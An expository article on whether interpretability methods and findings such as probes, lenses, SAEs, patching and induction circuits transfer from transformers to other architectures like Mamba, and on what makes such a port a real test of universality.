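# When applying an interpretability method to a new architecture yields new knowledge

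## Interpretability methods, model architectures and the universality claim

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. Engineers choose a network's design and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and nobody writes down the resulting computation. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that computation from the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces on a given input.

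Researchers developed most interpretability methods on one architecture, the transformer. (An architecture is a network's design, including its kinds of layers and how they connect, as opposed to its trained weights.) In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how far the field's concepts, tools and findings are specific to transformers. Researchers usually investigate this with a port, a study that applies a method developed on one architecture or setting to another. Some ports uncover how the new network works or test whether two different designs learn the same solution, while others show little more than that the method's code runs on the new network.

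### The transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. In a transformer each token has a running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts: attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

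$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Both steps are additions, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything earlier components added, leaving aside some rescaling between steps. A researcher can therefore ask what each component contributed.

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes query, key and value vectors. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the stream. Those weights form the head's attention pattern, which researchers can plot and read. The feed-forward layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, called a neuron,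 and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

### Other architectures

*Priming* (2026), a paper on converting transformers into hybrid models, describes a language-model layer as a sequence-mixing part followed by a feed-forward part. This description is useful for understanding alternative architectures, because several of them replace one part and keep the rest, including the residual stream.

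Recurrent models replace attention. Attention keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead carries a state of fixed size and updates it at each token. In a common modern form the state is a matrix $S_t$, with

$$S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t,$$

where $A_t$ fades or partly erases the old state, $v_t k_t^\top$ writes in the new token's key and value, and the query $q_t$ reads out the result $y_t$. State-space models are a closely related family. Mamba is the best known of them, and RWKV is another widely studied recurrent design. The saving in memory is large. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculated that for a text of about 32,000 tokens a standard attention layer stores 512 MiB, against 1.05 MiB for the recurrent layer they used. The cost is that a state of fixed size cannot hold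 everything, and recurrent models struggle to copy or recall exact passages.

Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers. Merrill and colleagues' model has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Hybrids are no longer rare. The LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, an undated count of 138 model entries, lists 32 with recurrent or linear-attention layers, and only one of those has no attention at all.

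Mixture-of-experts models keep attention but replace the feed-forward layer with many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The number of experts per layer ranges from 8 to 256 or more.

The remaining designs differ from an ordinary language model at a larger scale than a single layer. An encoder-decoder speech recogniser has two stacks of layers. The encoder turns audio into a sequence of vectors, and the decoder writes the transcript token by token, attending to its own earlier text and the encoder's output. Retrieval-augmented generation leaves the network unchanged but adds a search system that fetches documents and puts them in the prompt, so the answer can come from the documents or from the weights. A diffusion language model starts from blanks or noise and fills in many positions over repeated passes, rather than writing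 strictly left to right. It often uses a transformer to do this.

### The methods, and what each one needs

Several of the methods look for features, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to recognisable properties of the input. Single neurons would be easier to study, but they often respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines as a network representing more features than it has neurons by encoding them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

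A linear probe is the simplest tool. The researcher collects activations on labelled examples, such as sentences in the past or present tense, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation. High accuracy means that the information is present at that point in the network, but not that later layers use it. The probe may also have merely memorised its examples, so a standard check is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

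The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network to show which token the model would predict if computation stopped there. Intermediate layers may encode information in a different format from the last one, which garbles the readout. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned linear map and offset for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction. Neither lens requires attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) argue in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that the tuned lens depends conceptually only on pre-norm residual blocks, which normalise their input and add their output to the residual stream. Modern recurrent models have these blocks, but the original 2017 transformer does not, because it normalised after the addition. Paulo and colleagues think it unclear whether the idea behind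 the lens fits that design.

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour. In the version Paulo and colleagues used, the researcher records activations on pairs of prompts, where one prompt shows a behaviour such as refusal and the other doesn't, and averages the difference between them. Adding a multiple of that average to the residual stream while the model generates text should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting a multiple should make the behaviour less common.

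Activation patching tests cause and effect. Take the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the first, saves one internal activation, and inserts it at the same place during a run on the second. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carries information that the model uses to name the city. With $M$ as a score for the answer "Rome", the usual measure is

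$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{Louvre}}}{M_{\text{Colosseum}} - M_{\text{Louvre}}},$$

which is near 1 when the patch restores the whole effect and near 0 when it does nothing. Patching is how researchers usually confirm a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The method runs on nearly anything, though the result can be harder to read. In a mixture-of-experts model, as Barez and colleagues warn, a patch may change which experts the router picks further on, and the effect of the patch then mixes with the effect of the rerouting.

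A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that re-expresses each activation as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder maps an activation $h$ to a long list of feature strengths $z$, mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from them. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second, with its weight $\lambda$, keeps the number of active features small. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature most and try to name it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on activations with 768 dimensions, in both a transformer and a Mamba model. They chose SAEs because Mamba has hardly any counterpart to the transformer's feed-forward neurons, so a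 neuron-by-neuron comparison made little sense.

| Method | What the network must have | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations at some layer | Labelled examples |
| Logit lens | A residual stream and an output vocabulary | Nothing more |
| Tuned lens | A residual stream and an output vocabulary | Text on which to train one map per layer |
| Steering vector | An activation that later computation depends on | Contrasting pairs of prompts |
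| Activation patching | A component whose output one can replace mid-run | Two matched inputs and a score for the output |
| SAE | Activations at a fixed location | A large sample of inputs |

As the middle column shows, none of these methods requires attention, the one component that distinguishes a transformer from a recurrent model. Most alternative architectures also keep the residual stream, so one could largely predict from the architecture alone that a probe or a lens would give sensible output on Mamba. Methods that read attention patterns do not transfer as directly, because a recurrent layer does not compute attention weights explicitly.

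### The universality claim

Whether the findings carry over along with the methods is an older question. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks, using image classifiers as evidence. It claims that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third is the universality claim.

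They had much less evidence for universality than for their other two claims. Within a single network, they had seven lines of evidence for curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. These included a set of hand-written weights that largely reproduced the originals. For universality, they showed that curve detectors and another family, which detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, appeared in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They called this evidence "anecdotal". They said better evidence would require characterising several features, showing that those same features form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated responses alone would not be enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector respond to many of the same pictures but are different features.

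Olah and colleagues wrote that much of research strategy depends on how far universality holds. If it holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look them up in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few especially important models and hope that those stop changing.

"Across models" can mean several things, however. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data, and the versions of the claim differ in which of these varies:

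- Across random seeds, the design and the data stay the same, and the initial weights (usually also the order of the data) change.
- Across sizes, a network of the same design becomes wider or deeper.
- Across training data, the same design learns from a different collection, as when Olah and colleagues found their features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.
- Across architectures, the kinds of layers change.
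- Across modalities, the input itself changes, for instance from text to images or sound.

Evidence for one version of the claim is not automatically evidence for another. The four networks studied in 2020 have different architectures, but all are convolutional, built from small filters that slide across an image, so they provide little evidence about a pair as different as a transformer and Mamba. The versions also overlap, because two architectures cannot share their initial weights, and every comparison across architectures is therefore also a comparison across seeds.

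The universality claim is also imprecise. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) calls it a useful organising idea that lacks an operational specification, because it doesn't define what counts as "analogous". Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations converge as well. They find the weak form better supported, while *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) treats the choice between them as unresolved. As a result, whether two networks agree seems to depend a good deal on the level at which they are described. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and their results looked like a counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined such networks and concluded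 that all the architectures it studied use the same class of geometric shapes, which removes the counterexample.

### Method transfer and finding transfer

Porting an interpretability method to a new architecture can succeed in two senses. The method may give usable output on the new architecture (method transfer), or a mechanism found in the old architecture may also be present in the new one (finding transfer).

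Paulo and colleagues transferred the tuned lens from transformers to Mamba and RWKV models. The lenses they trained gave readable predictions from intermediate layers and outperformed the logit lens, as they do in transformers. This is useful for monitoring such models, but it doesn't show how a Mamba model arrives at its predictions, because many different mechanisms would produce predictions that improve with depth.

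Induction is an example of a finding that transfers between architectures. When a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, a language model tends to predict "Dalloway". In transformers, a pair of attention heads does this. One head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and the other finds the earlier place where the current token occurred and copies what came next. Mamba has no attention heads, so it could easily have used an unrelated mechanism. Wang and colleagues traced the computation in Mamba and found a structurally analogous circuit, with one difference in where the model stores the information.

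Neither kind of transfer guarantees the other. Researchers can't read an attention pattern directly from a Mamba layer, yet Mamba still has the induction circuit. An SAE may find interpretable features in a new network, but this doesn't show that the network works like the old one, or even that the theory behind SAEs applies to it. Barez and colleagues note that such methods can recover interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

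## What makes a study on a new architecture a test of universality

Finding a familiar mechanism in a new architecture is evidence for universality only if failing to find it would have been evidence against. This requirement comes from the debate over replication in psychology and biology. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as "a study for which any outcome would be considered diagnostic evidence" about an earlier claim, meaning that a result must raise confidence in the claim if it agrees and lower it if it disagrees. They reject the usual definition, on which a replication repeats a study's procedure to see whether the result recurs. In their example, a behavioural study of English speakers in the United States is moved to Tagalog speakers in the Philippines, where keeping the English materials would preserve the procedure but probably spoil the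 test.

Nosek and Errington call a study that meets only the first condition a generalizability test. If it succeeds, the claim extends to new settings, and if it fails, it shows at most a limit on where the claim holds. Researchers can tell which kind of study they are running by asking whether a contrary result would lower their confidence in the claim.

### Which ports qualify

Many studies that apply an existing interpretability method to a new architecture do not test universality. If a researcher trains an SAE on a new architecture and can't name most of its features, the researcher will probably suspect that the dictionary was too small or the training went badly, and the result won't lower anyone's confidence in universality.

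Whether a study on a new architecture tests universality also depends on the claim it addresses. The claim that induction circuits form in any network trained to predict text applies to Mamba, while the narrower claim that they form in transformers does not. Looking for induction in Mamba is therefore a replication of the broad claim but only a generalizability test of the narrow one. Researchers should say which claim they mean before they see the result. Otherwise, as Nosek and Errington warn, people can treat successes as tests of the claim and dismiss failures as studies of something else.

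Sometimes it is correct to dismiss a failed replication, though. Otto Loewi showed that a nerve in frogs releases a chemical that slows the heart, but he and others later failed to repeat the result. Loewi had used winter frogs, and summer frogs turned out to be much less sensitive to the chemical, so the failed attempts no longer counted as replications. Similarly, a mechanism's absence from Mamba could lead researchers to discover that the mechanism depends on attention, which would narrow the original claim without making the original observation wrong.

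### How much a result should change belief

Nosek and Errington's definition concerns the direction in which a result moves belief, and they note that successes and failures need not move it equally far. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Writing $U$ for the claim and $R$ for the result,

$$\frac{P(U\mid R)}{P(\text{not }U\mid R)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(R\mid U)}{P(R\mid \text{not }U)}.$$

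*Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* (Earp and Trafimow, 2015) uses this formula to work out how much a failed replication should reduce confidence.

Let $U$ be the claim that a particular mechanism found in one transformer forms in all language models, whatever their architecture. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the prior probability of $U$ is 0.6.

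| Port | Chance of finding the mechanism if $U$ is true | Chance if $U$ is false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To another transformer | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| To a model without attention | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| To a model without attention, using a method that works there half the time | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

On another transformer, success is likely even if $U$ is false, because the mechanism may depend on attention, which both models have. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, so a success barely changes the probability of $U$. A failure would be stronger evidence, but on these figures it happens only 9% of the time. On a model without attention, the ratio for a success is 3, and a failure is also strong evidence.

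The low figure of 0.30 requires both different architectures and a measurement that can come out negative. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a measurement problem in neuroscience, where researchers compare artificial networks with brain recordings. Networks with drastically different architectures and training all match the recordings about equally well, so a good match does little to show which network resembles the brain. Similarly, if almost any pair of trained networks would get a high similarity score, a high score between a transformer and Mamba is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

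Trying several models and reporting only the one that worked weakens the evidence from a success in the same way. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a framework for evaluating interpretability research, an AI agent checks whether a finding holds on a new model or new data, and gets up to three trials to identify suitable ones. This is reasonable if the agent judges suitability before testing the finding. If it instead judged a model or dataset suitable because the finding appeared there, the test would be much easier to pass. With the second row's figures and three independent attempts, at least one attempt succeeds 66% of the time even when $U$ is false, and a success raises belief in $U$ only to about 0.70 instead of 0.82.

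### When the method may be at fault

The table's third row is probably closest to a typical port. The researcher doesn't know whether the method works on the new architecture, and if it doesn't, it finds nothing. A success still raises belief in $U$ to 0.82, because the chances of success if $U$ is true and if it is false are both halved, which leaves their ratio unchanged. But a failure now has a probability of 0.55 if $U$ is true and 0.85 if it is false, so it lowers belief only from 0.6 to 0.49. A port like this is close to what Nosek and Errington call a generalizability test, since a success counts in full but the researcher can largely explain away a failure.

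The physicist Pierre Duhem described the underlying problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. A physicist derives a prediction from the hypothesis under test together with many other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong, but not which one. Duhem's example is Otto Wiener's test of F. E. Neumann's hypothesis that polarised light vibrates parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener predicted that, if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of beams would produce light and dark bands. He saw none and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the light's intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by measuring intensity with potential energy instead.

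*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) argues that even when evidence bears only on several hypotheses jointly, one can use probability theory to calculate how belief in each should change. In the third row, a failure lowers belief in $U$ by about a fifth but halves belief that the method works, from 0.5 to 0.25. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) objects that the standard calculation begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution, and offers a different Bayesian solution. A more practical difficulty for a port is that nobody knows the initial probability that the method works, which is assumed here to be 0.5.

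Repeating a failed study is less informative when every attempt uses a method that may not suit the new architecture. In an example by Earp and Trafimow, an admirer of the original researcher starts with odds of 50 to 1 that a finding is true. After ten failed replications with likelihood ratios between 0.5 and 0.8, the odds are 0.54 to 1, slightly against the finding. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each failure is independent evidence, which ten failures with one unsuitable method are not. Suppose a researcher tries the same method on a second model of the new architecture, and the method either works on both models or on neither. With the third row's figures, a second failure leaves belief at 0.50, slightly higher than after the first, because repeated failures make it more likely that the method is unsuitable.

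### Positive controls

A better remedy is a positive control, in which the researcher uses the method to look for something known to be there. PCI Registered Reports, a scheme that reviews study plans before the results are known, asks authors to consider such checks. Authors who propose them must specify them in advance and make them independent of the main hypothesis. Its example is a 1993 study in which researchers used the Galileo spacecraft's instruments to search for life on Earth. If they had found none, they would have had reason to doubt the instruments.

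A port can do the same. Before looking for a circuit in a recurrent model, a researcher can patch the entire internal state from one prompt into another. The state carries everything the model retains from the earlier text, so the answer should change, and if it doesn't, the patching code is broken. This control is fairly weak, since code that can replace a whole state may still miss a small component within it. A stronger control would be to train a small model of the new architecture on an artificial task, build in a mechanism of about the expected size, and check that the method finds it.

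When a perfect control passes, not finding the mechanism lowers belief to 0.18, as before, but when it fails, belief stays at 0.6 because the study has tested nothing. Real controls are imperfect. If a control passes 90% of the time when the method works and 20% of the time when it doesn't, not finding the mechanism after the control passes lowers belief to about 0.34.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows how much work a persuasive negative result takes. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model wrote the line, and replacing them changed the rhyme only when the researchers intervened there. Jacopin tested this on four open models roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller, using cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs. Jacopin split the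 original result into three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there.

Only the first claim held up. The effective position was nearly always the last token before the rhyme word, where a model that improvises would choose its rhyme. Random features also had most of their influence there, though their influence was much weaker. A single effective position was therefore likely whether or not the models planned, so finding one was weak evidence for planning.

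For the other two claims, the tools could have failed. When Jacopin injected a word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the line opened with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. The intervention at that position was clearly strong enough to affect the output. Jacopin then copied the entire residual stream at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme, without using the transcoder. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying.

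Jacopin treats these results as a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right given the difference in size. Jacopin also cites work by Hanna and Ameisen, who reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that it emerges with scale. The study lacks a control showing that the same open tools detect the plan in a model known to plan. Without that control, the negative result is strong evidence against plans that these tools would reveal, but weaker evidence against planning in general.

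### Five ways in which two circuits can correspond

So far "finding the mechanism" has been treated as a matter of yes or no. To make it more precise, Trott borrows from neurophysiology, where researchers match cell types across brains by several criteria because the individual cells vary. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in two models may correspond:

- **Function.** The components do the same job, wherever they are. For instance, both models have a component that performs the copying step of induction.
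- **Position.** The components sit at the same depth, either absolutely (layer 3 in both models) or relatively (halfway up in both).
- **Development.** They form at a similar point in training. Trott cites evidence that several specialised circuits begin to form after a model has read 2 to 10 billion tokens.
- **Relation to other components.** They connect to the rest of the network in the same way. For example, the copying head in an induction circuit relies on the output of an earlier head.
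- **Configuration.** They have the same geometric arrangement, such as occupying the same region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards function as the minimum standard and probably the only strictly necessary one. The other standards can fail even when function holds. In Trott's experiment on Pythia models, heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at similar times in training but in different layers.

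Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a similar split between two independently trained code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each programming concept, such as a `for` loop, Wilam collected the set $A$ of neurons that were active in every prompt containing the concept. A second set, $B$, came from prompts that contained the keyword outside its normal role, for example inside a comment. The share of neurons specific to the concept is then

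$$\text{concept fraction} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}.$$

The two models broadly agreed on which concepts had high fractions, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the concept-specific signal peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that the question "are circuits universal?" has no single answer, and acknowledges that two models are too few to tell whether the difference in depth comes from architecture, data or random initialization.

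Whether configuration holds depends on how strictly one defines it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compares models that differ only in their random seed and finds that their features point in different directions but match after a rotation. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the directions of feature $i$ in two such models, a single rotation $R$ gives $Ru_i \approx v_i$ for every $i$. Rotation preserves angles, so configuration holds if it means how the features lie relative to one another, but fails if it means the direction of each feature. The paper predicts that tools based on activations, such as probes and steering vectors, will transfer better than tools based on weights once researchers correct for the rotation.

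Some of these comparisons stop making sense when the architecture changes. Mamba has no attention heads, so a definition of induction that applies to it can't mention attention. "Layer 3" may also mean little if the two models have different kinds of layers. Relations between components are easier to compare. For any architecture, a researcher can ask whether an earlier component combines each token with the one before it and whether a later component uses the result.

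The choice also affects how strong a test the port is. If Mamba can already complete "Mrs" with "Dalloway" from earlier in the text, something inside it must perform that function. Finding a component that does so is nearly certain whether or not the mechanism is universal, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Finding the same two-step arrangement is less certain, because the model could have solved the task another way, so a match in relations is better evidence. Trott makes a related point in reply to the objection that function is enough, arguing that agreement in further respects increases confidence that two circuits are the same.

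### What a port can yield besides a test

A port that tests no earlier claim can still be worth doing, because it may show where the method stops working. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses and knowledge editing to architectures other than the standard transformer "with varying success". Wilam's results imply that even between transformers, a technique that probes or edits a fixed layer needs a new search for the right layer in each model, although a list of concepts from one model is a reasonable starting point for the next. To establish a limit of the method, however, a researcher has to show that it failed because of the architecture and not because of a bug or poor tuning, so this kind of result also needs a positive control.

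Applying a method to a new architecture may also uncover a new mechanism. This is most likely where the new architecture has a part that the old one lacked, such as a router or a recurrent state, but it can happen elsewhere. Wilam had developed the concept-fraction method on a small, sparse model of Python code. When applied to Qwen, the method showed that nine Rust keywords related to types and traits share an unusually large number of neurons. The average overlap between the keywords' sets of neurons was 0.54, against 0.11 for random groupings, though nothing in their surface syntax links them. This finding did not follow from any earlier claim. Later studies can test whether such a discovery holds in other architectures.

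Finally, a port may produce a practical tool. Duhem distinguished experiments of testing from experiments of application, which use accepted theory to get something done. Someone who measures a battery's voltage to light a bulb is not testing the theory of electricity. An engineer who trains a probe to flag unsafe output from a recurrent model needs to know how often the probe is right on new text, but doesn't need to know whether the model computes that output the same way a transformer does.

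## How much models of one architecture already differ

A comparison between architectures needs a baseline measure of how much seed variants (models of the same design trained from different random starts) differ from one another. Suppose researchers find a circuit in layer 3 of a transformer and its counterpart in layer 9 of a Mamba model. The difference may not be due to architecture, because a second transformer trained from a different random start might also have the circuit in layer 9.

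*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* asks whether two teams that train the same architecture on the same data get the same attention heads. If they don't, a circuit found in a single model may be an accident of that training run. The paper gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. Researchers shouldn't treat a circuit in that model as an account of the disease until they have found the circuit across several random starts.

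### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott measured this baseline for a simple mechanism, an attention head that attends to the immediately preceding token. Induction circuits in transformers rely on such heads. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives from token $i$ to token $j$, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + \dots + A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}.$$

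The score is the average share of attention that the head gives to the preceding token. A score of 1 would mean that all of the head's attention always goes to that token.

The study used Pythia, a family of open transformers released with several seeds and with checkpoints saved during training. Trott tested 36 models, nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), at 16 checkpoints each on sentences from ten English stories. The score of the highest-scoring head followed much the same course in every model. It began to rise steeply at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variation across all sizes and seeds.

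The results differed slightly between model sizes. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier, and their scores rose faster and peaked higher. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but little agreement beyond that. The findings about position also changed when Trott divided each head's attention to the preceding token by its attention to the current token, though the findings about timing stayed the same.

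A Mamba model performing the same operation one layer earlier or later than a transformer is weak evidence that the architectures differ. A Mamba counterpart that formed only after 50 billion tokens would be much stronger evidence. However, the correlations overstate how precisely the timing agrees, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate highly. The checkpoints are also dense only up to step 1,000, and the fitted curve puts the onset anywhere between about 500 and 2,000 steps.

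All the models trained on the same data, with about 2 million tokens per step, so the study can't separate the effect of tokens read from the effect of the number of updates. A comparison with Mamba would have to match the models on both. It would also need a different score, since Mamba has no attention weights to average. Trott acknowledges that the study measured only where heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

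### Differences between transformer families

Transformers from different developers usually differ in training data, tokenizer and design details as well as random seed. Some mechanisms recur despite these differences. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports attention heads that increment, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday", in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The paper treats this as evidence for a weak form of universality. The result shows only that the heads have similar functions, and because all three families use attention, it doesn't indicate whether a recurrent model would have a similar component.

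Models differ more in how they perform numerical comparison, the task of judging which of two numbers is larger. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares two 12-layer models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. GPT-2 Small concentrates numerical comparison in two attention heads. Pythia-160M uses five heads in layers 5, 7 and 8, together with a feed-forward component in the last two layers. That component helps about as much with making verbs agree with their subjects, so it isn't specific to numbers. The paper describes this as the largest qualitative difference between the two models.

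The result of comparing "the transformer" with another architecture may depend on which transformer is chosen. Comparing GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M can't show why their families differ, because the two models have different designs and were also trained on different data. With only one model from each family, we also can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

Pythia-160M's factual recall depends on a single, highly specific head, so it would still be a mistake to call the model "distributed". Agreement between model families also varies by task. *A Implies B* (2024) used activation patching on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B as they solved a propositional logic problem, and found that the important heads in both fall into the same four groups: those that locate the relevant rule, move information about it, process the facts, and make the decision. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.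 Whether a computation is localised seems to depend on both the model and the task, so testing a ported method on one task can't establish that a whole architecture is more or less distributed than another.

### Group operations

In large models, it is hard to tell whether two circuits differ or whether researchers have just described them differently. Researchers have also disagreed about small networks trained on mathematical tasks, even though they can inspect every weight and test every input.

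Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, such as all the ways of shuffling five cards, which combine by doing one shuffle after another. Mathematicians can represent each element $g$ by a matrix $\rho(g)$, chosen so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. Each group has a limited number of basic representations of this kind. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks work in three steps:

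1. The network converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. It multiplies them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. It scores each possible answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. This is largest when $c = ab$.

They tested the proposal on seven groups, using four seeds each of transformers and simpler feed-forward networks. They concluded that every network used this algorithm but the choice of representations varied, even between seeds of one design. Across 50 seeds trained on shuffles of five cards, most networks learned two representations, and some learned more. One representation, which records only whether a shuffle is "even" or "odd", was usually among them and was learned first, while another never appeared.

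Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, since the networks shared an algorithm, and against strong universality. They also found that transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the feed-forward networks, although they had more parameters.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the feed-forward set-up for shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. Nearly every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. For example, one coset contains all the shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1.

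A network could use these blocks to work out whether two shuffles in succession move a card from position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle sends the card in position 5 to one of five places, and the second brings a card to position 1 from one of five places. The answer is yes exactly when those two places match. On Stander and colleagues' account, a neuron adds two numbers, one for each shuffle. Each number depends on the place and might be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, with the signs arranged so that matching places sum to zero. Any other total means the answer is no. The answers to all 25 questions of this form identify any shuffle of five cards, so the network can find the combined shuffle without multiplying matrices.

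Part of the original evidence fits both accounts. Any function that depends only on where one card goes is a constant plus a combination of entries from one particular representation's matrices, so a neuron that tracks cosets would also pass a test for whether its inputs lie in that representation. Stander and colleagues report that it took extensive effort to work out why the two interpretations diverged.

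The networks here had the same architecture and the same task, so the disagreement came from the analysis. The same thing could easily happen when a method is ported to a new architecture. If one team describes a mechanism in transformers and another describes an apparently different one in Mamba, some of the difference may come from how each team did its analysis. The second team can check for this by running its own analysis on a transformer.

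### The clock and the pizza

A second dispute concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, which is also a group operation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers that added numbers modulo 59, one with ordinary learned attention and one with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight. They concluded that the two networks used different algorithms.

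In both algorithms the network places each number $t$ on a circle at the angle $wt$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus and the whole number $k$ is a frequency. In the clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, the network adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates of the inputs together, which attention can do. In the pizza algorithm the network instead takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, and a feed-forward layer then doubles the midpoint's angle. The scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

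$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. For a small example, take addition modulo 15 with $k=1$, so that neighbouring numbers are 24° apart. Here are three pairs whose answer is 4:

| Pair | Clock: combined point | Pizza: midpoint | Pizza: angle after doubling | Pizza: score for the answer 4 |
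|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 96°, distance 1 | 48°, distance 1 | 96° | 1 |
| 0 and 4 | 96°, distance 1 | 48°, distance 0.67 | 96° | 0.67 |
| 6 and 13 | 96°, distance 1 | 228°, distance 0.10 | 96° | 0.10 |

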